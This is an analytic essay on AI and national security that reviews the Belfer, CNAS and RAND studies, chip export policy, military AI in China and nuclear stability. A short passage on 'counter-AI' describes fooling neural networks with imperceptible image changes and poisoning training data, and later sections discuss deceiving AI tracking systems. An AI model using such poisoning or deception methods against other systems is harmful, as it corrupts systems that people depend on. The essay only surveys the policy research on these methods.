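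Ministers defended the decision in Parliament by saying that the engines were not on the secret list. Hansard, the official record of debates, shows that the government allowed the sale of ten Nene engines in September 1946 and fifteen more in March 1947 (*HC Deb 22 November 1948 vol 458 cc839-41*, 1948). A later entry adds 30 Derwent engines (*HC Deb 12 March 1951 vol 485 cc1035-6*, 1951). By the time of the 1951 debate, British troops were fighting in Korea, and one member of Parliament called the sale "a blunder of the first order".

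The sale lost Britain a good part of its lead. In a parliamentary debate that FlightGlobal covered, a junior minister put that lead at some five years in 1946, and a member cited an official statement that the engines had reduced it by about two. The MiG-15 reached Soviet squadrons in October 1949, and the Korean War began the following June. A two-year delay would have kept the fighter out of the first year of the war.

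*The Comet Affair* describes the MiGs as dominating Korean skies, which was true against bombers and older jets. They did less well against the newest American fighter, the F-86 Sabre. Smithsonian magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West* reports that the MiGs forced American B-29 bombers to stop flying by day from November 1951. The article also cites a 1970s US Air Force study that put the ratio at seven MiGs shot down by Sabres for each Sabre lost to a MiG. For 1951, when many of the MiG pilots were Soviet veterans of the Second World War, the ratio was about 1.4 to 1.

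The advantage from the sale was also temporary. At the May Day parade in 1954, the Soviets displayed large bombers with powerful jet engines of a newer type, which they had developed without a British or American model. Refusing the sale would have given Britain time and probably little else, but that time would have been valuable because a war took place during it.

AI chips now present the same problem on a much larger scale. In November 2026 a congressional committee released figures on licenses to export two powerful but not top-of-the-line chips, Nvidia's H200 and a rough equivalent from AMD. According to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of these chips for companies with Chinese ties by May 11, about a quarter of the number the two manufacturers had requested. The approvals,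 which do not always lead to sales, included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

The Commerce Department promoted chip sales abroad while also restricting them. Three people told The Information that the head of the department's export-control bureau had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Yet *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a new rule that restricted sales to third-party data centers in countries under an arms embargo and required licenses for five more countries. Nvidia then stopped the shipments itself, despite having approval. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion of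 the chips in its latest quarter.

The weakness of Lesson 3 is that it supports both halves of this policy. Attlee's government and the Commerce Department both knew that the product had military uses. They needed a way to decide how much security to give up for how much trade, and "promote and restrain" does not provide one. The Nene is also an imperfect guide to chips. A small sale did most of the damage because the Soviets needed only a few engines to take apart, but Chinese companies want chips mainly to run them, so the number sold matters a great deal.

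### Lesson 4: safety needs its own organizations

The US Navy has operated nuclear reactors at sea since the 1950s and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. American nuclear weapons have a worse safety record. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. In 1966 another B-52 collided with its refueling plane over Spain, and two of its bombs scattered plutonium near the village of Palomares.

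Allen and Chan used this contrast between submarines and weapons to argue for formal safety organizations. In the Navy, a single office, which Admiral Hyman Rickover led for three decades, controlled reactor design and the training of reactor operators. Across all four technologies, Allen and Chan found that safety improved when the government created a safety organization and gave it enough resources, including skilled staff and "the authority and access to win bureaucratic fights".

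The comparison probably exaggerates what an organization can do. A reactor that fails leaves a submarine without its main power, so even a captain who cares only about performance wants a safe one. A nuclear weapon must never go off by accident but must always work when the president orders it, and many measures that prevent accidents make it harder to ensure that the weapon works. Weapons designers had safety specialists too, but they faced a more difficult trade-off. Still, the advice is sensible, because someone responsible for safety is more likely to notice a danger than someone trying to meet a delivery date.

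AI could easily resemble the weapons more than the reactors. In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Bipartisan Policy Center warned that competition could push states to deploy untested, poorly understood systems, which could cause accidents and unintended escalation. Officers under that pressure will see a safety office as a source of delay.

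The Navy could refuse a reactor because it was the customer, which gave Rickover an advantage that a government AI safety office would lack. Most of the important AI systems come from companies that sell to everyone, and a government office can refuse them only on behalf of the government. Allen and Chan suggested organizations for "investigating and promoting" AI safety in both government and commercial systems, a much weaker role than Rickover's. Judging by their own example, the power to refuse was a large part of what made the Navy's office effective.

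### Lesson 5: the national interest changes with the technology

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, after the United States had spent more than two decades developing them. Allen and Chan attributed his decision to the weapons' falling cost and complexity. A cheap weapon of mass destruction is most useful to countries that can't afford an expensive one. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from showing poorer countries how to make a substitute.

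Stealth aircraft, which are very hard to detect by radar, are the opposite case. They took so much money and engineering skill that no rival could build them for years. Allen and Chan presented stealth as proof that a well-chosen investment can shift the balance between attack and defense and give the United States a lasting edge. The two cases imply that a rich country should develop expensive weapons and discourage cheap ones.

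The study's recommendation to invest in military AI may conflict with this rule. Allen said in an online question session, which Nextgov covered, that stealth was traditionally so costly and complicated that "nobody else can do it", whereas AI "might be cheap and easy and widely available". He even thought that AI might make stealth obsolete. If he was right, the United States had the same reason to discourage military AI as it had had to give up germ weapons.

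In 1969 the American government could slow the spread of knowledge about biological weapons by ending its own program, because it was doing much of the work. In 2017 companies were developing AI for their own reasons and would have continued whatever the Pentagon did. Allen and Chan therefore advised the government to shape the technology, for instance by paying for the applications that rivals would find hardest to copy. This advice seems reasonable, but following it is much harder than the stealth example suggests. Stealth had one main customer, which could keep the work secret. The most capable AI models of 2026 resemble stealth in cost, but competitors match them within months.

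### If restraint worked for germs, why not for AI?

Lesson 5 depends on a superpower, the United States, giving up a whole class of weapons, although lesson 2 presents restraint in military AI as close to hopeless. Other countries followed the American decision, and most have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and banned biological weapons. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its program, which continued until the country collapsed. The treaty had no inspection system that could have exposed this.

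The lessons conflict partly because they compare categories of different breadth. The convention bans biological weapons but allows other work in biology, including military research on vaccines. "Military use of AI" is about as broad as "military use of biology", which includes the work of army doctors that nobody would propose banning. A germ weapon should instead be compared with a single application of AI, such as a program with the power to launch nuclear missiles.

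But Allen and Chan also made the broader claim that outright bans on AI applications in national security are "unrealistic". The bioweapons case is evidence against this, though how much it counts depends on why the restraint worked. Germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops, so American officers lost little when Nixon gave them up. Generals might likewise agree to keep AI away from the nuclear launch order, which few commanders want to give up anyway, but they would fight hard for software that finds enemy missiles in satellite images.

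Cheating would also do more harm if the forbidden application were useful. The United States kept to its renunciation of germ weapons despite Soviet violations because it thought itself better off without such weapons regardless. It could not as easily tolerate a rival's secret use of a decisive AI system, and software is easy to hide. On balance, lesson 2 is right about AI in general but too pessimistic about particular uses. The Belfer study partly concedes this in its eighth recommendation, that the government study which AI applications it should try to restrict by treaty.

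### The eleven recommendations

Four recommendations were meant to preserve American technological leadership. The Pentagon should hold war games to look for disruptive military innovations, pay for long-term strategic analysis, choose its research projects more carefully, and invest heavily in "counter-AI".

Allen and Chan wanted a "RAND Corporation for AI" to do the analysis. They had in mind RAND's role in the early Cold War, when the Air Force paid civilian analysts to study nuclear strategy and sometimes got findings it did not expect. In the 1950s, for example, RAND researchers showed that American bombers at overseas bases were vulnerable to a surprise attack. A permanent institute can study a question for years, whereas officials often change jobs before it is answered. No single institute took this role for AI. In 2018 Congress created a temporary body, the National Security Commission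 on Artificial Intelligence, whose first assessment was its *Interim Report*. CSET has done similar work since 2019 with private money.

Officials would ask a set of screening questions about each research proposal before funding it, to favor work that would give the United States a lasting advantage or reduce a serious risk. This applies lesson 5 to the budget. Stealth would easily have passed such a test, but a cheap attack drone that anyone could copy might not have. The test requires officials to predict how quickly a technology will spread, which is hard.

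Counter-AI means defeating a rival's AI systems and protecting one's own. By 2017 researchers knew that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misidentify it. Researchers could also corrupt a system by adding misleading examples to its training data. An army might use such tricks to hide its tanks from a rival's image-recognition software. But Allen pointed out that everyone might have access to the same technological building blocks. A weakness in a rival's system would then probably exist in American systems too, and an agency that kept the weakness secret to exploit it would leave its own side exposed.

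The study listed its next three recommendations under peaceful use. They were the money for basic research at IARPA and other agencies, a public request for companies to tell the Pentagon about dual-use AI, and more support for In-Q-Tel. The CIA helped set up In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment firm, in 1999 to give intelligence agencies access to new commercial technology. The label "peaceful" does not fit the last two recommendations well, because they would mainly help defense and intelligence agencies obtain commercial AI.

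The study's case for In-Q-Tel contains an arithmetic slip. It gives the firm's $120 million as 0.0016% of a $75 billion total, but the ratio is 0.0016, which is 0.16%. The argument still holds, since 0.16% is also a very small share.

The remaining four recommendations dealt with catastrophic risk. Besides the treaty study, Allen and Chan wanted dedicated AI safety organizations in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. They also wanted DARPA to fund research on fail-safe systems, which default to a harmless state when something goes wrong, and they asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA) to look for ways to counter AI forgeries.

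The government later carried out several of these recommendations, at least in part. Others gave similar advice, so the study may have had little influence on those decisions.

| Recommendation | Later action |
|---|---|
| Long-term strategic analysis | Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. |
| Counter-AI | DARPA began a program in 2019 to protect machine learning from deception. |
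| Basic research | The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 authorized more money for the National Science Foundation and other agencies. |
| Possible treaties | The State Department launched a declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, which is not legally binding. |
| Safety organizations | The NSA announced an AI Security Center in 2023, and the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute. |
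| Fail-safe research | DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy program in August 2017, probably too soon for the study to have inspired it. |
| AI forgery | A law of December 2020 directed NIST and the National Science Foundation to support research on detecting forgeries. |

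## How CNAS described AI as a source of national power

The CNAS researchers who wrote about AI in 2018 compared it with electricity rather than the atomic bomb. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued for this comparison in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in May 2018. He called AI an "enabler" and a general-purpose technology, meaning one that has many uses and changes many industries. Software that tags vacation photos does much the same job as software that searches drone video for the Pentagon's Project Maven, whereas missiles and tanks have no comparable civilian use.

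Horowitz also wrote, with three co-authors, the report on strategic competition that CNAS published in July. They pointed out that electricity gave armed forces some revolutionary devices, such as radio and radar, and many minor improvements, such as electric detonators in place of burning fuses. The combustion engine also changed what countries needed, because armies with trucks and tanks had to have oil. The four wanted to know what countries would likewise need for AI.

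### Electricity and the bomb

Greg Allen co-wrote both this report and the Belfer study, which predicted that AI would affect national security at least as much as nuclear weapons had. That prediction is compatible with the CNAS claim, which is about how AI's effect comes about rather than how large it is. A modern army could hardly fight without electricity, even though electricity is not a weapon.

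The comparisons point to different policies. The atomic bomb changed the balance of power within weeks in 1945, whereas factories and armies took decades to make full use of electricity. An official who compares AI to the bomb will want to be first, while one who compares it to electricity will worry more about training people and reorganizing departments.

The Belfer ratings also suit weapons better than they suit a technology like electricity. Allen and Chan gave each technology a single rating for destructive potential, but a single rating for electricity would not make sense, because a light bulb and a radar-guided gun differ in how much they can destroy. If AI is like electricity, officials need to rate each of its applications separately.

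The electricity analogy conveys how many things AI might change, but it is a poor guide to how fast an AI capability can cross a border. A country that wants a power station has to build one, whereas a trained AI model can be copied in full.

### How earlier technologies shifted power

CNAS looked for patterns in three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain mechanized before its rivals, which took decades to catch up. In the second, in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, several countries competed in industries such as chemicals and cars, and none dominated. In the third, which began with the microprocessors of the 1970s, the United States pulled further ahead.

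A country's first-mover advantage depended partly on how easily others could copy its innovations. France invented exploding shells, but the British adopted them faster and used them better. Germany's standardized railways helped it defeat France in 1871, and other countries then copied them fairly easily.

The willingness to reorganize also mattered. A sustaining innovation helps an organization do its existing work more efficiently, while a disruptive one forces it to work differently, which successful organizations are often slow to accept. The leading mainframe makers, for example, underestimated personal computers until many customers had switched.

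The main military example is the aircraft carrier. Britain invented it in 1918, when its navy already had the world's best battleships, and British admirals wanted carriers for launching planes to spot targets for those battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own. Within a generation, the battleship had lost its dominance. Carriers were also hard to use well, and Horowitz notes that the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed.

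The example leaves out another cause of Britain's trouble. From 1918 until shortly before the Second World War, the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft and had other priorities. British admirals were also aware of what carriers could do. In 1940, a year before Pearl Harbor, their carrier planes put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto. For AI, this suggests that which part of a government controls the technology matters, as well as whether its officers have enough imagination.

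Some of the history in the CNAS report is questionable. It says the First Industrial Revolution made Napoleon's mass conscription possible, but France began mass conscription in 1793, before it had industrialized. Horowitz's article from two months earlier gives mass conscription as an example of a change that did not come from technology.

The Belfer study used stealth aircraft as its example of a lasting advantage. Unlike railways, stealth technology had no commercial market to help it spread, because airlines had no use for it. Horowitz regarded stealth as an outlier, so a government should not expect AI to provide a similarly lasting advantage.

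Horowitz had a general theory of such cases, called adoption capacity theory. According to the theory, an innovation spreads more slowly if it costs a lot or requires armed forces to reorganize, and the few forces that adopt it gain more. He applied the theory to AI in two scenarios.

In one scenario, the most useful military AI is similar to commercial AI, as with image recognition. Companies in many countries would develop it, and nobody would lead for long. Horowitz thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or at least quick followers. In the other scenario, the most useful military AI has no civilian equivalent, which might be true of software that coordinates a whole battle. Rivals would have to steal or reinvent it, and competition would stay mostly among the United States, China and Russia.

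The outcome so far has parts of both. The leading models of 2026 are commercial products, but American and Chinese companies make nearly all of them. Horowitz had allowed for this, warning that high computing costs could "help the rich get richer". Most other countries have obtained advanced AI by buying access or downloading models rather than building their own.

Horowitz also feared that the United States would repeat Britain's mistake. The US Navy had tested the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier without a pilot. But the Navy then paid for a refueling drone to support its piloted fighters instead of developing an armed version. The refueling drone was a sustaining innovation, whereas an armed one might have threatened the position of fighter pilots.

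Later research places even more emphasis on how a technology spreads. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe drew mainly on the case of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly but slowly, and that countries benefit most if their civilian industry has already absorbed the technology. Ding extended the argument to economic power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In his account, the United States rose in the second industrial revolution because it trained many ordinary engineers to use new machinery, although Germany led in advanced chemistry. If Ding is right, having the best AI model a few months early matters less than how many companies and government offices can use a good one.

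### The six proposed elements of AI power

CNAS suggested six things that might matter to AI the way oil had mattered to engines: data, talent, computing power, organizations able to adopt AI, cooperation between government and companies, and the willingness to act. It did not rank them.

Machine learning needed large datasets in 2018, and many people expected China's size to be an advantage. Kania cited a projection that China would have 30% of the world's data by 2030. But CNAS warned that data is less interchangeable than oil, since phone records are useless for recognizing objects in satellite images. Kania also wondered whether synthetic data would make this advantage less important.

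Both cautions look right. Language models learn first from text that companies in many countries can collect, then partly from machine-generated examples and practice on problems with checkable answers. Data on how an enemy's forces behave is still scarce, and a large population does not help a government collect it.

**Talent.** In 2018, people with new doctorates in AI could often earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. By 2025 Meta was reportedly offering a few researchers more than $100 million, so the best people are still scarce. Kania cited LinkedIn figures from early 2017 of 850,000 filled AI jobs in the United States and 50,000 in China, although LinkedIn probably undercounted Chinese workers. China's disadvantage has since shrunk. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, most of whose researchers had studied at Chinese universities, released R1, which came close to the best American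 reasoning models.

**Computing power** has probably become the most important of the six. *National Power After AI*, which Daniels and Chang wrote for Georgetown's CSET in 2021, cites a finding that the computing used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between 2012 and the training of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo.

CNAS argued that training an AI model takes far more equipment than running or copying it, so AI is like hardware during training and like software afterward. Access for others therefore depends on who owns the trained model and whether the owner will share it.

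This argument has held up well, as Chinese companies have published the weights of strong models. CNAS expected people to download trained models for free, but did not predict that the best ones would come mainly from companies in the country trying to catch up. Giving a model away makes commercial sense for a company that is behind, because it has less to lose and can gain users. The supply also depends on Beijing, which has announced draft export controls. A CNAS commentary described them as a possible shift away from open weights.

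The argument was weaker on the computing power needed to run a model. Since late 2024, companies have improved their models' answers partly by letting them compute for longer on each question, and they often run many copies on one task. A country with few chips can download a strong model and still be unable to use it on a large scale.

**Organizations.** CNAS thought that working out how to use AI first would probably matter more than inventing it first. An organization's ability to use AI is the hardest element to check, because armies seldom reveal how well they use new software.

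**Public-private cooperation.** CNAS judged that China had a "significant edge" here because its policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian and military organizations to share technology. Kania co-wrote the report but was more cautious in her own work, writing in *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation* (Kania 2018) that "considerable challenges remain" in bringing the two sectors together.

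The American half of the comparison has held up better. Google left Project Maven after its employees protested in 2018. Earlier in 2026, the US government declared Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, a supply chain risk, which effectively barred it from government work. American companies built the strongest models despite these disputes. Cooperation between companies and government therefore seems to affect how well a government can use AI more than whether its country leads in developing it.

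**Willingness to act.** CNAS had in mind countries that restrict some uses of AI, for example to protect the privacy of health data. This element treats restraint as reducing national power, but a government that refuses to deploy an unreliable system might end up stronger than one that deploys it.

Daniels and Chang made a related criticism of the idea that whoever adopts the most AI soonest will win, because it ignores the accidents and vulnerabilities that come with adoption. They kept the first four CNAS elements but doubted that anyone could turn such a list into a general measure of power. In 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its economic output, but it still built a navy that could challenge the American one.

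CNAS also argued that AI would make population size less valuable to a country and good scientists more valuable, just as railways had once made steel more valuable. The point about scientists may need revising. AI models can now prove new theorems, so they may partly replace scarce experts instead of adding to the advantage of countries that have many.

Daniels and Chang write that AI could change what governments want. More than 1.5% of East Germany's population worked for its secret police as employees or informers. If software can do much of this work, authoritarian rule becomes cheaper and may tempt more governments. The CNAS list is based on the assumption that countries' goals stay the same, so it doesn't cover this kind of effect.

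### Kania's evidence on the Chinese military

Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* was CNAS's most detailed study of how a rival might use AI. She found that Chinese military thinkers expected today's "informatized" warfare, which relies on information technology, to give way to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would be just as central. Some foresaw a battlefield "singularity," when combat would become too fast for people to follow. Commanders would then supervise machines without approving each action.

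Much of the evidence of progress came from people with something to promote. CETC, a state-owned electronics company, flew a swarm of 67 drones in November 2016 and one of 119 in June 2017. A private company flew 1,000 at a show in Guangzhou. Horowitz said that a swarm in combat must be able to adapt after an enemy shoots part of it down, and the number of drones in a display does not show whether it can. Kania said it was unclear how sophisticated the 1,000-drone display was.

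Other evidence was less conclusive. In September 2017 an AI program beat human teams 7 to 1 in a war-gaming final at the PLA's National Defense University. Chinese media praised an "external brain" for commanders that had reportedly reached some units by the end of 2015, but gave few details of what it did. Kania noted that the PLA might lack the data to train such systems, since it had no recent combat experience and knew even less about its opponents' forces than about its own.

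Kania thought that the PLA's command culture would affect how it used AI, but she could not tell whether that culture would lead to more automation or less. Senior Chinese officers tend to distrust their subordinates and keep decisions for themselves, so they might prefer machines to people, or they might refuse to give up control to machines. Kania called her analysis "somewhat speculative".

She was right about China's intentions. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that President Xi Jinping urged the PLA to speed up intelligentization in a 2017 speech to the Communist Party's congress. The PLA's abilities are still much harder to establish. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that weapons advertised as intelligentized drew on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles, and that their sophistication was difficult to evaluate. Nouwens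 (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concluded that outsiders could not accurately measure how far the PLA had integrated AI.

### China, India and Russia

The July 2018 CNAS report compared three countries that might challenge the American lead. In China, private companies had started the AI boom and the state was now trying to direct it. The government assigned self-driving vehicles to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and voice technology to iFlytek. Cities joined in, and Beijing planned a $2.12 billion park for up to 400 AI companies.

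India had many engineers but too few AI specialists, and its AI start-ups had raised less than $100 million between 2014 and 2017. Its defense ministry had set up a task force on military AI that February. In Russia, the military was taking the lead, and total AI investment was only about $12.5 million. CNAS nevertheless thought that Russian work on robots and AI-guided missiles could have a real effect on the battlefield.

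These figures cover a planned technology park, several years of start-up funding and a national investment estimate, so they cannot show how far apart the countries were. The ranking they suggested was still about right, since China is the only one of the three with companies near the frontier of AI in 2026. In Russia's war in Ukraine, both sides have relied heavily on cheap drones, some of which use AI to reach a target when jamming cuts off the pilot. This fits CNAS's point that a country can gain from military AI without leading in research.

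The authors expected small, rich countries such as Israel and Singapore to gain the largest relative edge from AI, because it lets them use capital in place of scarce workers. This makes the choice of case studies odd, since one on a small, rich country would have tested the idea better than one on another large country.

### The dispute over "arms race"

By 2018, people who disagreed about military AI were using the same phrase, "arms race". AI and robotics researchers used it in a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons. On March 2, 2018, the *Wall Street Journal* published *The New Arms Race in AI* (Barnes and Chin, 2018), about the Pentagon's alarm at Chinese military investment.

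Kania objected seven weeks later in *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (Defense One, 2018). She argued that AI is neither a weapon nor a single technology, and that it might affect security most through the economy, for instance if automation put many people out of work. Researchers and companies in rival countries also cooperate on AI, and both sides often benefit. Kania did not deny that armed forces were competing, and she still called AI a strategic technology.

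Foreign Policy's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine, but still predicted "many AI arms races" among many countries instead of one between the United States and China. Its disagreement with Kania was partly about vocabulary, since both articles described a broad competition with blurred lines between civilian and military work.

Scholars usually reserve "arms race" for rivals that build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other. In 2018 Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official who wanted more spending on AI, said of such a race that "we're not yet in it". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), which quotes Griffin, also rejected the label. It is hard to test whether the label fits now, because China does not publish reliable figures for its spending on military AI. Companies are racing to build better models, but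 mainly to sell them.

CNAS also responded to prominent Americans who compared AI to the space race. It replied that the race to the moon had involved two governments, whereas AI involved many countries and companies. It still thought that the United States might need a "Sputnik moment", a public shock like the one caused by the Soviet satellite launch of 1957. The report incorrectly dates the first Soviet launch of a person into space to 1958 instead of 1961.

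Other critics were more concerned with the label's possible effects. New America's *AI Competition Is Bigger Than the Military* warned that treating AI as one technology could lead American officials to mishandle its risks and miss opportunities. Hass and Balin thought talk of an arms race hid more than it explained. According to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), the idea of a race could create new dangers, for example if governments rushed to use unsafe systems.

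The phrase "arms race" remained in use despite these objections. In January 2020, the introduction to *The Diplomat*'s interview with Kania, *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition* (Gady, 2020), still listed the "fallacy" of an AI arms race among the topics. "Competition" is the better word for AI as a whole, but "arms race" may be accurate for particular weapons, such as drones and the defenses against them, where armies respond directly to each other.

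### Doubts about brittle AI

Predictions about AI and national power assume that AI will work outside the laboratory, and in 2018 there was good reason to doubt that. Kania's article called the technology "nascent and brittle", and the CNAS primer warned that systems could fail outside the setting they were designed for. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues developed these doubts in *Policy Roundtable*, a set of essays that the *Texas National Security Review* published in 2020.

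Missy Cummings, an engineer at Duke University, gave the most skeptical account. She described an image-recognition program that identified a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck in normal positions. When researchers showed it the vehicles at unusual angles, its answers included a punching bag, a parachute and a bobsled. Cummings argued that AI did well at games because the possible moves are known, and that it would be unreliable in war, where they are not. She noted that no company had run self-driving cars for a sustained period without a safety driver, and that DeepMind had earned little money beyond its successes in games.

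Several of these points are now out of date. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments can, and two of the company's researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. The best models can also now do many different tasks, whereas each version of AlphaZero could play only one game.

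The doubts about how AI would perform in war have held up better. In the same roundtable, Paul Scharre of CNAS pointed out that wars are rare, so armies have little realistic data for training and testing their systems. A model might perform perfectly in exercises and fail in combat. Enemies will also try to deceive it. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University noted that American forces in the Vietnam War scattered sensors through the jungle to detect trucks and the smell of urine. The North Vietnamese could fool the sensors with empty trucks and animals.

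Cummings also warned that a country could gain from pretending to have powerful AI, because its rivals might waste money trying to match it. AI is harder to verify than a warship, which foreign observers can see in port, because they cannot tell from a demonstration whether software or a hidden team of people is doing the work. Commercial claims are now easier to check because anyone can test a company's public models. Military systems are still secret, however, and a government that has to guess at a rival's abilities may well assume the worst.

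## RAND on AI and the survival of hidden nuclear missiles

Misjudging a rival's military software is most dangerous when the software might be able to find nuclear weapons, and much of RAND's 2018 study is about this danger. Geist and Lohn examined whether AI could, by 2040, help one country destroy the missiles another hides for retaliation, and what might happen if the second country merely feared this was possible.

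### Mutual assured destruction

For much of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union lived under mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which any all-out attack would bring retaliation that destroyed the attacker's society. Geist and Lohn describe MAD as a condition rather than a strategy, and both governments hoped to escape it. President Reagan asked scientists for a missile defense that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and the Soviet Union developed an elaborate civil defense program.

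Mutual assured destruction depends on second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons a country can still use to retaliate after an enemy's first attack. Missiles in underground silos became vulnerable once other missiles were accurate enough to hit them. The United States, Russia and China therefore put weapons on submarines, and Russia and China also use mobile launchers, mostly large trucks that carry a missile from one hiding place to another. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States has no such trucks because people would not have accepted nuclear missiles on their roads.

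A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. It would have to be almost perfect to disarm a major nuclear power. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine could lose dozens of cities.

Protecting allies is harder than deterring an attack on oneself. Under MAD, an American president who used nuclear weapons to defend Western Europe would have risked American cities, and Europeans doubted that any president would do it. Denis Healey, a British defense minister, reckoned that 5% credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95%. The United States built a huge arsenal partly to convince its allies, but Soviet leaders saw it as a possible preparation for a first strike.

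### Three kinds of strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals lack a significant incentive to take provocative action. Geist and Lohn distinguish three kinds.

First-strike stability exists when no country can launch a surprise attack without expecting devastating retaliation. Crisis stability concerns a confrontation that has already begun, like those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s. Leaders in a crisis are afraid to look weak, and the other side can mistake a move meant as a signal for preparation for war. Arms race stability exists when neither side has a military advantage it could exploit, which removes a reason to keep building weapons.

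A measure that improves one kind of stability can damage another. The threat of immediate, overwhelming retaliation protects well against surprise attack, but it is dangerous in a crisis because a false alarm could trigger the retaliation. In 1983, for example, the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. A country can also make its retaliation more certain by building more missiles, but its rival may then do the same.

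All this is harder with more countries involved. Geist and Lohn count six nuclear states during the Cold War, five of which regarded the Soviet Union as their main enemy. There are now nine, with overlapping rivalries. The United States would like to track the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power such as North Korea, but Russia and China fear that the same technology could later threaten their own launchers. *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the situation "almost unmanageable".

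### What the workshops discussed

The first of RAND's three workshop groups considered three scenarios for the coming decades besides the collapse of the New START treaty. In one, China caught up with the American and Russian arsenals. In another, Pakistan used small nuclear weapons to drive out invading Indian forces. In the third, a collapsing North Korean government attacked its neighbors. The participants worked out what forces each country would have and then looked for uses of AI that might interest that country.

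Parts of two scenarios have since come true. New START expired in February 2026, and China is building hundreds of missile silos, although its arsenal is still much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals.

At the second workshop, seven participants worked in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. They split into small groups to discuss whether AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group disagreed, and its members included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to make fakes that fool another. This group thought most machine learning is inherently easy to fool, so a country could hide its launchers by deceiving the AI looking for them.

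The doubts about AI came from the group with more expertise in it. Two small groups are weak evidence, but if the pattern is general, nuclear planners may tend to overestimate what a rival's AI can do.

The third group discussed how to protect American forces from tracking by AI. They suggested attacking the sensors and communications that supplied the AI with data, instead of the AI itself. The second group had made a similar point about arms control, which was that AI may be hard to control but governments could monitor the sensor platforms it depends on. Some of the AI researchers also thought governments might be able to control the supply of chips.

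### Four futures and three camps

Geist and Lohn sorted the participants' expectations about AI into four possible futures.

| Future | What happens to AI | Effect on nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Machines hopelessly outmatch people | AI saves or destroys humanity, so nuclear policy hardly matters |
| Limited breakout | Abilities jump suddenly, but AI is still worse than people at some things | Depends on how AI fails |
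| Continuous incremental progress | AI reaches a similar level in small steps | Depends on how AI fails |
| Plateau | Progress stops when current techniques mature | Little change, unless AI has already advanced a lot |

They concentrated on the two middle futures, which they thought would look much the same by 2040, and set superintelligence aside because they considered it of limited relevance. Events up to December 2026 fit the middle futures well. AI has improved enormously without reaching a plateau, and the best systems outperform people at many tasks but still make mistakes.

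Geist and Lohn's reason for setting superintelligence aside is less convincing. They considered only a superintelligence that saves or destroys humanity, and left out one that obeys a government and might be extremely good at finding that government's targets. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy on 80,000 Hours, said that very rapid AI progress could change the outlook for deterrence.

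The participants also fell into three camps. "Complacents" expected AI to make little difference. They thought that even in 2040 it would lack the data to find launchers reliably and be unable to tell them from decoys. "Alarmists" expected AI to upset the nuclear balance and wanted to keep it out of nuclear decisions. Some had worked on earlier military algorithms and been disturbed by how badly they performed.

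The third camp, the "Subversionists", emphasized how easily an enemy could trick an AI system. This could make war less likely, because a country that can fool its rival's tracking system has less reason to worry about its own missiles. It could also make war more likely, because a country that thinks it can fool its rival's warning system may be tempted to strike first.

Geist and Lohn acknowledged that Complacents may have been underrepresented. The workshops are useful as a collection of arguments, but the number of people who supported each one is weak evidence of which is right.

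### Hitting a launcher that moves

American interest in using AI against mobile missiles goes back to the 1980s. A research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE) tried to use rule-based expert systems to turn reconnaissance data into plans for nuclear attacks on Soviet launchers. SAPE would not have controlled any weapons, and B-2 bomber crews would have carried out the plans. The AI of that time was not good enough for this, but Geist and Lohn thought newer methods might be.

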